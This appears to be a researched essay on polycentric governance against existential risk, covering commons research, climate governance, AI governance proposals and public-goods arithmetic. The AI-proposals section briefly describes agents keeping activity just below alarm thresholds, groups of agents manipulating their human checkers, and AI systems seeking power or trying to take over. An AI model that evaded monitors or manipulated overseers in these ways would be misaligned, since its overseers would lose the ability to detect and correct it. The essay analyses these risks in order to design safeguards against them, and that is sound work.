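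Some critics say that the principles leave out the main cause of success. Michael Taylor and Sara Singleton argued that Ostrom's successful groups could meet the principles because they were communities of "mutually vulnerable actors". Others point to markets, which can make a village less dependent on its forest or fishery and so less interested in preserving it. Cox and colleagues accept that the list is incomplete, but they found that the harshest criticism came from theoretical papers, while studies with data were mostly favourable. On a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive), the 91 studies averaged 3.73, and the nine purely theoretical ones averaged 2.33.

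### Climate action at many levels

Climate change tests polycentric governance on a planetary scale. In 2009 Ostrom advised acting at every level without waiting for a complete global settlement. The Paris Agreement of 2015 moved some way towards her approach. Each country sets its own target under common rules for reporting and review, while cities, regions and companies make their own pledges.

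When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for 3 to 3.5 degrees of warming this century. In 2025, the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that policies already in force would lead to about 2.8 degrees, and that fully delivering national pledges would lower this to between 2.3 and 2.5. The agreement's goal is well below 2 degrees, and global emissions still rose by 2.3 per cent in 2024.

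It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from having many centres. Solar panels and batteries became far cheaper over the same period, partly because a few large governments subsidised them heavily. There is no case of a single global climate authority to compare against, and the local efforts that get publicity may not be the ones that cut emissions. The record does show that many centres can make progress without a supreme authority and still miss a target they have all endorsed. For climate change, a partial result is valuable because 2.5 degrees of warming would do much less damage than 3.5.

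Morrison, Adger and colleagues write in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* (2019) that many polycentric systems are struggling to cope with the pace of environmental change. They list problems documented in earlier research, including high coordination costs, free riding, gridlock and outright failure to carry out policy. They mainly criticise researchers for describing how many centres a system has and how they connect while neglecting how much power each one holds.

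### Power among the centres

Morrison and her co-authors distinguish three kinds of power. "Power by design" is formal authority to make rules, raise taxes and distribute money. "Pragmatic power" belongs to the people who put rules into practice and can enforce, bend or ignore them. "Framing power" is the ability to shape what others see as the problem, which lobbyists and the media often have without holding any office.

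Their example from climate policy is REDD+, a scheme under the United Nations climate convention that rewards developing countries for preserving forests. The convention sets the formal rules, but national governments, local elites and foreign "carbon entrepreneurs" have used their practical control to bypass safeguards for indigenous communities and take the benefits. The World Bank and other organisations with offices in Washington, Geneva and London influence which goals and places receive money. REDD+ formally has many centres of decision-making at many levels, but the people who live in the forests may have little say.

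Officials can make a rule ineffective without repealing it, as happened at the Great Barrier Reef. Australian national law, state law and a World Heritage listing all protect the reef, but officials sympathetic to industry used their discretion to avoid applying the relevant rules to new threats. Morrison and colleagues add that having many institutions can hide such behaviour. When several bodies share responsibility, outsiders find it harder to see which of them failed.

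Power at one level can also obstruct cooperation with the others. Di Gregorio, Fatorelli and colleagues studied land-use policy in Brazil and Indonesia in *Multi-level governance and power in climate change policy networks* (2019). They found that powerful groups operating mainly at national level hampered interaction between levels. National bodies concentrated on cutting emissions and local ones on adapting to climate change, which made it harder to combine the two.

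One reply from defenders of polycentric governance is that power is unequal under every kind of government, as Morrison and her co-authors agree. A single authority over the world's forests would also have local officials who bend rules and lobbyists who influence its goals, and forest communities would have nowhere else to take a complaint. So the criticism supports a single authority only if someone can show that such an authority would restrain the powerful better.

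Another reply is that the theory already addresses power. Vincent Ostrom expected centres to be unequal and built his argument on constitutional checks between them. This is a good answer for formal authority but a weaker one for pragmatic and framing power, because a constitution can forbid one body to command another but can hardly forbid it to persuade others or control the information they depend on.

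Power can also help, since a strong centre may persuade weaker ones to act together, and weaker ones can form coalitions. Local organisations have used REDD+ to win more secure land rights for some indigenous groups. Tormos-Aponte and García-López trace how the climate justice movement, a polycentric network, gained a part in global climate governance, though they also examine conflicts among its member groups. These examples show that weaker participants sometimes gain from having many places to press their case, but not how often. Morrison describes measuring the effects of power imbalances over time as a major challenge for research.

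Morrison and her co-authors suggest that highly decentralised arrangements may suit familiar problems, where people agree on a solution and power is fairly even. New problems with little agreement and very unequal power may need a more centralised form of polycentric governance. They offer this as a question for research. If they are right, it matters a good deal for advanced AI, because a handful of companies and states hold most of the capability and nobody has an established solution. An assessment would then need to cover each centre's formal powers, and also who sets the threshold at which a pathogen monitor raises an alarm and whose model drafts the list of threats that everyone else works from.

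### From villages to the survival of humanity

Cox and his co-authors could not say whether the design principles hold for large systems, because they had studied only communities. They thought it plausible that several would, including fair sharing of costs and benefits, participation in making rules, and ways to settle disputes. Existential risk also differs from a village commons in ways other than size, and each difference affects a different part of the evidence.

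**Small groups and the whole planet.** The number of participants may be the smallest obstacle to a global arrangement. Only nine states have nuclear weapons and only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, while many irrigation systems have far more members. But each of these states and companies is an enormous organisation, whose leaders may make a promise that their successors, soldiers or engineers do not keep.

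A more serious gap is that there is no world government. American police departments could rely on state laws, courts and a constitution. Irrigation communities in New Mexico took disputes with one another to outside courts, and some of the resulting settlements, now more than a century old, still govern how they share water. There is no comparable world court that every state must obey, which is why the economist Scott Barrett asks what makes treaties enforce themselves. The seventh principle, that outside authorities should respect the users' right to make rules, presupposes that such authorities exist. The police and commons studies therefore show what independent bodies can do within a wider legal order, but offer much less evidence on whether they can create one.

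Many successful commons depended on trust between people who expected to deal with one another for the rest of their lives. In the Nkayi District of Zimbabwe, villagers preferred to take the time to agree about water rather than impose penalties. The village that seemed most successful at managing its water also stood out for its farming, its other joint projects and its public celebrations. Rival states and companies have much weaker ties, although their officials and scientists can get to know one another through repeated meetings and joint inspections. Emergency aid between police departments often worked without a formal agreement, but relationships of that kind take years to build, and a technological race may not leave enough time.

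Trust among members also doesn't restrain people who never joined the arrangement. A farmer who takes too much water still wants the canal to work next year, so a small fine and the neighbours' disapproval may be enough to stop him. Someone who hopes to kill as many people as possible has no such interest, so graduated penalties are unlikely to deter that person. Such penalties can still regulate the laboratories and companies from which the attacker might obtain a weapon.

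The monitoring that worked well in the commons studies took little effort, largely because the activity took place in the open. A grazing cow is easy to see, and in one Peruvian irrigation system, farmers watered the fields section by section, so everyone was present when a neighbour took a turn and cheating was difficult. Activities that could threaten humanity can be much harder to observe. Someone can alter a virus in a private laboratory without neighbours noticing, and a thief can copy an AI model while leaving the original in place.

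AI systems could narrow this gap by searching sewage, shipments or computer networks for signs that people would miss. But accountability would still matter. Of the 28 commons whose monitors were users or answered to them, 27 succeeded. A detection system controlled by one state or company would provide monitoring without this accountability. Secrecy makes accountability harder to arrange, because people cannot easily judge a monitor if they are not allowed to see its evidence.

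**Some failures to protect humanity may be final, unlike the failures in the commons studies.** This difference does the most damage to the argument from trial and error. Water users near Los Angeles, whom Elinor Ostrom studied for her doctorate, pumped so much groundwater that salt water seeped into the basin. The damage alerted them while they still had time to negotiate. As with the inshore fisheries, people could learn from the error because they survived it and it stayed local. A sufficiently lethal pandemic or an uncontrollable AI system might be neither survivable nor local. In his early paper on existential risks, Bostrom concluded that "there is no opportunity to learn from errors."

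When failures are rare, a set of rules can also look successful for decades and still be far too dangerous to keep. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But if the chance of nuclear war had been 3.6 per cent in each of those 81 years, the world would still have had about one chance in twenty of avoiding one. This record therefore cannot confidently rule out an annual risk that high, which would make a nuclear war about 97 per cent likely over the next hundred years. The record is even less informative about extinction, because nobody would be left to observe it afterwards.

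People can still learn about weaknesses from events less severe than a catastrophe, such as small outbreaks, laboratory accidents, false alarms and staged exercises. Several centres using different methods will discover more of these weaknesses than one centre would. Ten health agencies could reasonably try ten ways of detecting a new virus, as long as the virus that some of them miss is a harmless one released as a test. They could not experiment in this way with rules about who may build a lethal pathogen. Centres therefore need freedom to vary their methods of detection and response, but much stricter common limits on the activities that could cause the catastrophe.

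The argument favours a single guardian less clearly than it may seem to. A guardian could stop many countries from each taking a separate risk. But like those countries, it would have to avoid a fatal mistake without having made one before, and it would have no other society whose example might reveal the error.

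## Proposals for sharing protection among AI systems and human institutions

The research on commons and police departments covered only human institutions. Since 2025, several writers have proposed ways for AI systems and human institutions to share authority, some drawing directly on Elinor Ostrom's work. Most want to control the dangers of AI itself, and few ask whether the same arrangement could stop a pandemic or another catastrophe that AI did not cause.

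### Institutions without shared values

Much research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue goals that people want, rests on the assumption that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free from coercion, would eventually agree on one ethics. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". If it is true, engineers could in principle work out that ethics and build it into a single powerful AI. One well-known proposal of this kind, "coherent extrapolated volition", aims at what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

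Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, compare the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers can replace and still get a consistent geometry. They drop the axiom because deep disagreements seem to persist however much education, information and time people have. Given such disagreements, a single guardian built to serve "human values" would have to impose some people's values on everyone else. Leibo and colleagues want to extend to AI the institutions that already allow people who disagree to live together, such as courts, legislatures and habits of compromise.

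Under the "appropriateness framework", AI systems receive much more information about the setting they work in, and communities shape the norms of the systems they use. The systems keep adjusting as people approve or penalise their behaviour. Users, application developers, platforms and regulators share authority over what counts as appropriate, while the company that supplies the underlying model maintains basic safety limits for everyone. An AI system decides how to behave within those norms. For example, a risky joke might suit an assistant for comedy writers but not one that gives technical support.

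The framework assumes that some people and some AI systems will seek power. It is meant to prevent any one party, or a close coalition of people and AI systems, from gaining overwhelming power. Leibo and colleagues therefore put more weight on monitoring and penalties than on perfecting each AI's motives. They acknowledge that a powerful system might manipulate or ignore people's feedback, and respond that feedback mechanisms should be decentralised and grow stronger under attack, but they do not explain how to achieve this. The users and developers in their scheme also depend on the company behind the model, which could change the model for all of them at once. They would be independent centres only if they could switch to another supplier.

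The same paper identifies two obstacles to any joint effort against existential risk. Almost everybody supports preventing human extinction until somebody has to say which sacrifices are acceptable and who should make them, so an effort may never start. If it does start, free riding may weaken it, as it weakens climate agreements. Both obstacles apply to pandemics as much as to AI. But common rules do not require shared values. Leibo and colleagues point out that societies with different values can still condemn extreme acts such as war crimes. Similarly, they could agree to ban pandemic weapons without agreeing on the reasons.

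*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats the distribution of power as a problem of constitutional design. It counts some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside People, the State and Enterprises. An AI system is an actor if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it, as when a bank's fraud detection system freezes an account. Calling a system an actor does not imply that it is conscious or should be a legal person. The four actors hold economic, authoritative and physical power, along with two kinds of power over information: control of data, and influence over how people interpret it. Each actor is supposed to check the others.

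People can check AI by refusing to use it, states by banning it or requiring a means of shutting it down, and companies by limiting what they train it to do. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues write that AI can check them in turn by manipulating people's choices, undermining governments through misinformation, and disrupting markets. These are ways of exercising power, and several are plainly abuses, whereas Madison had in mind lawful powers, such as a court's power to strike down an official's order. A comparable power might let a protective AI system publish its evidence when a government conceals an outbreak, but none of the mechanisms in the article would authorise that.

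Its proposals for human institutions are more useful. Local communities could veto the use of an AI system, people could override AI in high-stakes decisions, and any authority given to AI would expire unless somebody renewed it. Public, private and open-source developers would compete. Higher-level bodies could compel AI operators to provide evidence, and the law would bar AI from deciding matters such as criminal sentences and asylum claims. Governments would also build their own AI infrastructure so that they and their citizens did not depend entirely on companies.

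A British example shows why the power to withdraw authority matters. In 2020 the government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams had been cancelled, and the algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools. After a public outcry, the government went back to teachers' assessments, which it could do because the teachers were still there and knew how to assess their students. A health service that had let an AI system replace all its epidemiologists would have nobody to take over if it withdrew the system's authority.

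Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say that their framework assumes liberal democracies with market economies. Protection against existential risk must also include other countries, since a pathogen or a dangerous AI system could come from any of them. Globally, the article recommends treaties and standards to coordinate on existential risks, while letting countries differ on other issues, but it does not set out a design for these treaties and standards.

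### Rules for a market of AI agents

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers how AGI might arise without anybody building such a system. Many narrower agents could pass tasks to one another until the group could do what no member could do alone. To write a financial report, one agent might collect news and company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse them and a fourth assemble the result. Businesses have reason to build such networks because specialist agents are often cheaper than the most capable models. Safety tests on individual systems could miss the danger of this "patchwork AGI", since no single moment would mark its arrival.

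The argument that groups of AI systems will reach AGI before any single system does has weakened. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that most models could not complete software tasks longer than three hours, but the strongest agents have since far exceeded that limit. The paper's proposed safeguards do not depend on which comes first, because a world with several AGIs would also need rules for how they interact.

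*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper on which these safeguards build, sorts economies of AI agents by whether somebody designed them or they simply emerged, and by how freely their activity can affect the human economy. Without intervention, the likely result is one that emerges by accident and has few barriers. Tomašev and colleagues want a designed market in which every connection to the outside world has a monitored gate. They propose four layers of protection:

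- **Market design.** Each agent has a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner. Before a high-stakes task it deposits a bond, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. Automatic circuit breakers slow down suspicious agents and, in an emergency, pause all non-essential activity.
- **Baseline safety.** Before an agent may enter, it must resist manipulation, allow authorised people to shut it down and leave records that others can audit.
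- **Monitoring and oversight.** Software looks for groups of agents that are turning into a stable "intelligence core". Several independent bodies of trained people can investigate and intervene.
- **Regulation.** The law assigns liability, insurers charge more for riskier agents, and authorities limit how much power and computing capacity any agent, owner or group can accumulate.

AI systems would make ordinary trades, judge whether an agent had fulfilled a contract, and order halts when people would be too slow to do so. People would approve actions with serious effects outside the market, investigate incidents and write the rules. The centres in this design are mainly the overseers, regulators, auditors and insurers. The agents have little independence, because they need permission to enter the market and others can stop them at any time.

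Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a dangerous capability could escape through any of the connections that make the market useful. They also note that a capable group of agents might overwhelm or manipulate the people who check its work. Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless customers will pay extra for certified safety.

Agents might also learn to keep their activity just below the level that triggers an alarm. The proposed remedy is to keep the triggers secret and vary them. Financial auditors do something similar, but secrecy weakens accountability to users, which was associated with success in the commons studies.

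The most serious weakness is the market's shared infrastructure, which includes a central directory of identities. Whoever captured the directory could disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger but leave the remedy to future work. Several directories that recognised one another's records would reduce the danger, although an agent expelled from one might try to register with another. A less developed proposal, *Polycentric Governance of Sentient Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), has a similar problem because it gives state-paid experts the final say over the commercial release of AGI.

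### Tools for a world of many AIs

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on emerging technologies, argues in *Multipolar AI is Underrated* that people have neglected alternatives to a single controlling AI project. It uses "multipolar" to describe a future in which many AI agents, people and groups of both cooperate under shared protocols, institutions and norms. This is closer to polycentric governance than to multipolarity between great powers.

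The essay concedes that a future with many AI systems could put biological and computer weapons into many hands, and that some of these systems might keep trying to take over. It argues that a single project would also be dangerous, because people inside it would compete for ultimate power, the most ruthless might win, and fewer outsiders would test its AI for deception. It adds that concentrated rule has historically gone together with totalitarianism and genocide, but this evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from individual states, none of which governed the world. The essay concludes only that futures with many AI systems deserve more study, whether or not they prove safer.

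Its main contribution is a list of technical building blocks. One example is seL4, a small operating-system core. Each program running on it can reach only the memory and functions it has explicit permission to use, and engineers have proved mathematically that this separation holds. Autonomous systems secured with seL4 withstood attacks in a challenge run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The principle, called least authority, also applies to protective AI systems. One that searched sewage for pathogens could have permission to read genetic sequences and send alerts, but no means of closing a laboratory.

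Another building block, homomorphic encryption, would let a person decide which of an AI system's conclusions can be read. It allows a computer to work on data without decrypting it, so a model could produce encrypted predictions that only the holder of a key could decrypt. The method is not yet practical for large AI systems.

The essay also proposes AI "fiduciaries", personal agents that seek and negotiate beneficial agreements for their owners. If two such agents could read each other's code, each could check beforehand whether the other would keep a promise. Other proposals include specialised scientific tools in place of general agents, and AI forecasters that watch for coming dangers.

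In this future, individuals, companies and research groups would be decision-making centres, and some AI agents might be too. AI systems would search, forecast, negotiate and look for security flaws, while people set goals and kept control. These tools make cooperation easier for those who want it, but they offer much less protection against someone who wants to release a pathogen and can do it alone.

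A future with many AIs also requires that none of them pulls far ahead. A self-improving AI could pull far ahead if it doubled its abilities in much less time than its rivals needed to catch up. If training a successor takes three to six months and the rivals are only a few months behind, it would complete at most one or two rounds of improvement before they caught up. The rivals could also form a coalition against it. But an AI may be able to improve without training a successor from scratch, in which case training time would slow it much less.

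Having many AIs would give developers more than one chance to get an AI's values right, since later systems could correct or replace a faulty early one. However, competition might favour systems that devoted no resources to human welfare. Well-behaved systems could contain a dangerous one only if there were enough of them and attack was not much easier than defence.

### Making defence easier than attack

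Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants to change that balance deliberately by speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves without giving more power to a central authority. He explains this programme in *d/acc* (2025), short for decentralised, democratic and differential "defensive acceleration". It covers biological, physical, computer and information defence.

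Buterin argues that decentralisation and defence depend on each other. If attack is easy and power is dispersed, the world faces constant danger until either a catastrophe happens or somebody takes permanent control in the name of protection. But a central authority that provides the defence may itself be dangerous. He suggests that government-funded research may have started the Covid pandemic, a claim that remains disputed, and criticises the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

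To illustrate the programme, he imagines a new virus in 2042. Sewage monitoring and public data have helped stop two earlier outbreaks. The day after scientists sequence this one, owners of pocket air testers can download an update that detects it. Hospitals expect to be able to make a vaccine from open-source instructions within weeks. A personal AI assistant recommends places with clean air, using data that thousands of people share through privacy-preserving methods. Most people rely on ventilation and filters, and 60 per cent wear a mask when a tester detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak fades in two months without anybody forcing people to comply.

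Whether this would work depends heavily on the virus. Suppose that the 60 per cent who follow the advice infect nobody and the rest behave as before. Transmission then falls to 40 per cent of its earlier level, so the outbreak shrinks only if filters and ventilation have already cut new infections to fewer than 2.5 per case. For a virus as contagious as measles, which infects at least 12 people per case in a population without immunity, filters and ventilation would have to prevent about four-fifths of infections. An attacker could also choose a pathogen that spreads in some other way. The programme would still make many attacks less destructive, and it requires far less surveillance than Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, which Buterin cites as an example of extreme central control.

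Critics from the AI safety community told Buterin that these defences could take decades to build, while superintelligent AI might be only a few years away. He finds this the most compelling objection to his programme. The milder of his two responses is legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI that causes harm, and perhaps for the owners of equipment that an AI system hijacks. Owners would then have a reason to secure their computers and laboratories in advance.

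If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware could contain a chip that lets the hardware run only if three international bodies all sign an authorisation every week. At least one of the three would have no military ties. Each signature would apply to every device in the world, so the bodies could not favour one country or company.

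Since all three bodies must sign, any one of them could halt the hardware by doing nothing. Someone would have to capture all of them to keep a dangerous AI system running, but a mistake or blackmail at one could shut the hardware down worldwide. A pause would also switch off protective AI systems that ran on the same kind of hardware, when people might need them most. Buterin thinks that armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and that governments tend to exempt them from safety rules. A pause would therefore have to cover military hardware, where states would resist it most.

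### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Main centres | What AI systems decide | What humans decide | Dangers addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness framework | Users, developers, platforms, regulators | How to behave within local norms | Norms, safety limits, penalties | AI that destabilises society; domination by any person, group or AI |
| Safeguarded agent markets | Overseers, regulators, auditors, insurers | Trades, contract checks, emergency halts | Rules, investigations, approval of serious outside effects | AI only, especially groups of agents |
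| Four societal actors | People, states, companies, some AI systems | Delegated matters outside barred fields | Overrides, renewals, barred fields | Mainly AI and concentrated power |
| Multipolar AI | Individuals, companies, research groups, perhaps AI agents | Searches, forecasts, negotiations, flaw-finding | Goals, permissions, use of encryption keys | Mainly AI and concentrated power; also computer attacks |
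| Defensive acceleration | Individuals, hospitals, local groups; three bodies for a pause | Advice to users, analysis of shared data | Whether to follow advice; whether to pause AI | Pandemics, physical and computer attacks, disinformation, AI |

Only Buterin's programme offers substantial protection against existential risks that do not come from AI. The agent-market design covers only dangers from AI. The appropriateness framework and the four-actor model are also about AI, but their ideas on collective action and limits to power apply more widely. Foresight's tools could help protect computer networks and verify agreements, but the essay presents them mainly as a case against centralised AI. None of the proposals covers the prevention of nuclear war in much depth.

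The proposals also differ on who should be able to stop whom. Tomašev and colleagues want overseers who can halt an entire market, Buterin would let any of three bodies stop most of the world's AI hardware, and Foresight relies largely on voluntary cooperation. All of the proposals leave important decisions to people, which protects people only if they can still judge the work of AI systems far more capable than themselves.

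### A composite arrangement

The most useful parts of these proposals can be combined with lessons from commons and policing. Several states, international bodies and independent organisations would each run protective AI systems, with overlapping coverage of pathogens, computer networks, weapons and AI development. None could overrule or switch off another's systems on its own. The AI systems could search for threats, share warnings, repair defences and order brief, reversible halts, but each would have access only to the data and equipment its task required. Human institutions independent of the operators would decide on anything lasting or irreversible, such as the use of force or a longer halt, and each system's authority would lapse unless they renewed it at regular intervals. All centres would accept common rules that banned the most dangerous activities, required them to report incidents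 and admit one another's inspectors, and provided a way to settle disputes. No state, company or AI system could control more than a fixed share of the protective systems or their computing power, and people wronged by one centre could complain to another or leave. Every centre would also help spread defences such as clean indoor air, vaccines and secure software, so that fewer threats required surveillance or force.

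## Which protective tasks many centres can perform

Ten pathogen monitors, each run by a different government, might protect people much better or much worse than a single monitor would. Each extra monitor helps if a pathogen has to get past all ten, but may add a weakness if an attacker only has to find the most careless one.

### Three ways that efforts combine

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. Economists had usually assumed that its supply is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule the supply equals the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule it equals the largest.

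Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three with a city under attack. The strength of the city's wall may depend on the total work put into it. If the attackers can climb over at the lowest point, only the height of that point matters. If the city has several walls, only the highest may matter.

The rules define three kinds of protective task. The result of an aggregate-effort task depends on the sum of all contributions. A weakest-link task fails for everyone if any one participant fails. In a best-shot task, one participant's success is enough to protect everyone.

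Scott Barrett built *Why Cooperate?* (2007), his book on global public goods, around these distinctions. He gives an example of each in *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a Resources commentary. Deflecting an asteroid would take a single best effort by one capable country. Eradicating smallpox needed every country, since the virus could have spread again from anywhere it remained. Slowing climate change depends on the world's total emissions.

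Many real tasks are less extreme. Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link was a dike around a circular island, where the sea comes in at the lowest section. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, point out that, depending on the shape of the land, a higher section might still help even if a neighbour's is low. They call a task "weaker-link" if the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count, and "better-shot" if the largest matters most.

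### Ten centres with a 5 per cent chance of failure

Suppose that ten centres each have a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and that their failures are independent. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because centres that rely on similar AI models may fail together.

A best-shot task fails only if all ten centres fail, which has a probability of 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. A weakest-link task fails if any one centre fails, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. For an aggregate-effort task, the chance of failure depends on how much effort is enough. If any eight of the ten centres can do the job, it fails about 1.2 per cent of the time.

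A single centre with the same 5 per cent failure rate would perform the weakest-link task far better than the ten. Dividing the world into ten territories, each with its own protector, therefore makes failure at this kind of task more likely unless the protectors are much more reliable. Each would have to fail only about 0.5 per cent of the time to match the single centre.

Overlapping protection lowers the risk. If two independent protectors cover each territory, a territory is exposed only when both fail, which has a probability of 0.05², or 0.25 per cent. The chance that at least one of the ten territories is exposed is then 1 − (1 − 0.05²)¹⁰, or about 2.5 per cent. With three independent protectors per territory, it falls to about 0.12 per cent.

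This improvement is possible with ten centres instead of twenty. If the ten territories form a ring and each centre covers its own territory and the next one, a gap appears only when two neighbouring centres fail in the same year, which has about a 2.4 per cent chance. This assumes that a centre can watch two territories as well as it can watch one, and that governments let a foreign centre operate inside their borders. Without that access, the failure of any one centre leaves its territory uncovered.

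Even 2.5 per cent a year is far too high for a catastrophe from which nobody recovers. Over a century, it compounds to about a 92 per cent chance of at least one failure. With three protectors per territory, that chance is about 12 per cent, which is still alarming.

A gap in protection does not always lead to a catastrophe. With one protector per territory, a single attacker who chose a territory at random would have only a 5 per cent chance of finding it unprotected. The 40 per cent figure applies to an attacker who can find the gap and reach it, or to a world with would-be attackers in every territory. Protectors can therefore benefit from hiding which of them is out of action, though secrecy also makes it harder for others to step in.

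### Where the main dangers fit

Asteroid deflection is the clearest best-shot task, because several countries could prepare missions and one success would save everybody. The countries would still have to agree on which mission flies first, since two uncoordinated attempts could interfere. Asteroids fall outside Bostrom's types of vulnerability, which classify dangers that come from technology.

Vaccine design is close to best-shot. Arce and Sandler class it as better-shot because a second success can also be useful, as with polio, where the Salk and Sabin vaccines both helped. A vaccine could reduce the harm from a pathogen used as a weapon in a Type-1 vulnerability, in which small groups can easily cause mass destruction. Ten laboratories trying ten designs would have a much better chance of success than one laboratory trying one. But a design protects nobody until factories make the doses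 and health workers give them, which depends on aggregate effort.

Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link task, and the eradication of smallpox proves that many governments can complete one. Smallpox was killing over a million people a year when the campaign began. The last case of natural spread occurred in Somalia in 1977, and Barrett credits the success there to isolating the patient and vaccinating the people he had met. Somalia's government fell in 1991. Barrett, writing while the country was still a failed state, thought there was a good chance the same campaign could no longer succeed.

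Controlling dangerous biology is also a weakest-link task, and it is harder than eradicating smallpox was. Health workers who missed a smallpox case could still find the next one, but a government that fails to stop the release of an engineered pathogen may get no second chance, and its failure exposes every other country.

Bostrom suggests reducing the number of links by having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. In the worked example, a weakest-link task fails about 14 per cent of the time with three participants and about 40 per cent with ten. The proposal would reduce the risk only if synthesis machines did not spread anyway, and it would give the few companies considerable power over biological research.

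Writing a software patch is a best-shot task because everyone can copy a good one, but installing it is closer to a weakest-link task, since one unpatched machine may let an attacker into a whole network. Arce and Sandler list protection against computer viruses among their weaker-link goods. Failing to install patches resembles a Type-2b vulnerability, in which many people each do a little damage for their own convenience. A software flaw would create a Type-1 vulnerability only if individuals could use it to devastate civilisation.

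Nuclear restraint belongs to Type-2a, in which a few powerful actors have both the means and the incentive to cause devastation. All nine nuclear-armed states must show restraint, so it is a weakest-link task. Barrett devotes a chapter to "mutual restraint", or agreeing what states ought not to do. Arce and Sandler class treaty verification as better-shot, because one excellent inspector can find a violation that others missed. States that must all hold back can therefore still benefit from several inspectorates.

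The worked example does not fit nuclear war well, because failures of restraint are not independent. If one state puts its missiles on alert, others have more reason to fear an attack and to strike first. An extra inspectorate that reassures both sides could reduce that fear, but another nuclear-armed "protector" would probably increase it.

Containing dangerous AI involves several tasks with different structures. Discovering how to make a powerful system safe is a best-shot task, because one success is enough if the discoverer shares the method and others use it. Preventing anyone from building or releasing an uncontrollable system is a weakest-link task, because a single failure defeats it. The danger is Type-2a while only a few developers can build such a system and each fears losing the race. It moves towards Type-1 if ordinary computers become sufficient to build one. It could also be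 a Type-0 accident, in which even well-coordinated developers go ahead because they wrongly believe that a system is safe.

Sharing safety methods can also create risk. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) notes that some safety work also makes AI more capable, and that some of it requires advanced capabilities. A laboratory that published everything it knew about safety might therefore help a careless rival catch up. Vaccine research poses a similar problem when it also explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

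Many centres are most useful against Type-0 accidents before anybody acts. Ten teams could check the calculation that an experiment is safe, and one team that found the mistake could save everyone. Checking is therefore a best-shot task, but only if every laboratory that could run the experiment will stop when a single team objects.

### Who has reason to contribute

Although the arithmetic favours best-shot tasks, participants have more incentive to contribute to weakest-link ones. Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions tend to fall short of the ideal level least under the weakest-link rule, more under the sum rule, and most under the best-shot rule. A participant who neglects one link of a chain reduces their own protection too. When one success is enough for everybody, each participant can hope that somebody else will contribute. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental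 Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions with players who contributed one after another and found strong support for them.

Hirshleifer used the theory to explain why people often behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. Governments may not feel the same pressure before a pandemic, because a gap in laboratory security doesn't make that dependence obvious the way a flood does.

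In Varian's model, each participant chooses how much effort to make by weighing it against the value of a working system. In a weakest-link task, nobody gains by exceeding the effort of the least willing participant. Everyone may settle at that participant's preferred level, or get stuck at a lower one, even zero, because no one benefits from raising their effort alone. If one participant commits first and the others can see it, the model predicts the best of these outcomes.

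Adding participants makes the problem worse if they differ. The state that finds biosecurity most expensive will probably face higher costs in a group of a hundred than in a group of ten. Since that state sets the level of protection, the system becomes less reliable as it grows. In aggregate-effort tasks, however, reliability improves because new participants may include one that can contribute more cheaply.

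Richer states therefore have a selfish reason to pay for monitoring in poorer ones. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book, writes that weakest-link goods give every country some reason to support the stability of all the others. But aid cannot fix every weak link, because a government may doubt the danger or want the weapon for itself.

Barrett and Anomaly differ on whether states would pay for best-shot protection. Barrett is confident that somebody would pay to deflect an asteroid on course for Earth, since even one country acting alone would gain more than it spent. Anomaly replies that such goods still tend to be undersupplied, because leaders would prefer another capable country to bear the cost. Both can be right about different dangers, since an asteroid with a known impact date allows little delay, whereas a vaccine against a pathogen that nobody has built yet is easy to leave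 to someone else.

Arce and Sandler analyse a game with this problem. Two countries both benefit if either contributes, but each prefers the other to do so. If each decides at random, with a one-in-two chance of contributing, there is a one-in-four chance that neither contributes. An institution can avoid this outcome by telling each country when it is its turn. It doesn't have to command either of them, because a country told to contribute knows that the other has been told not to, and so has a reason to contribute. A similar rota could assign each family of viruses to at least two vaccine laboratories.

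Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a few powerful states might supply some AI safety because they would gain enough to make it worthwhile even if nobody else helped. That could work for safety research, but it would not be enough to prevent the release of dangerous AI if developers elsewhere could also build it. They also warn that great powers acting separately may worsen the race between them.

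### The unilateralist's curse

Having many centres also increases the danger that one of them will do too much. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member wants to act only if the step would do more good than harm, but each may misjudge it. If the step would do more harm than good, a larger group is more likely to include someone who mistakenly thinks it worthwhile.

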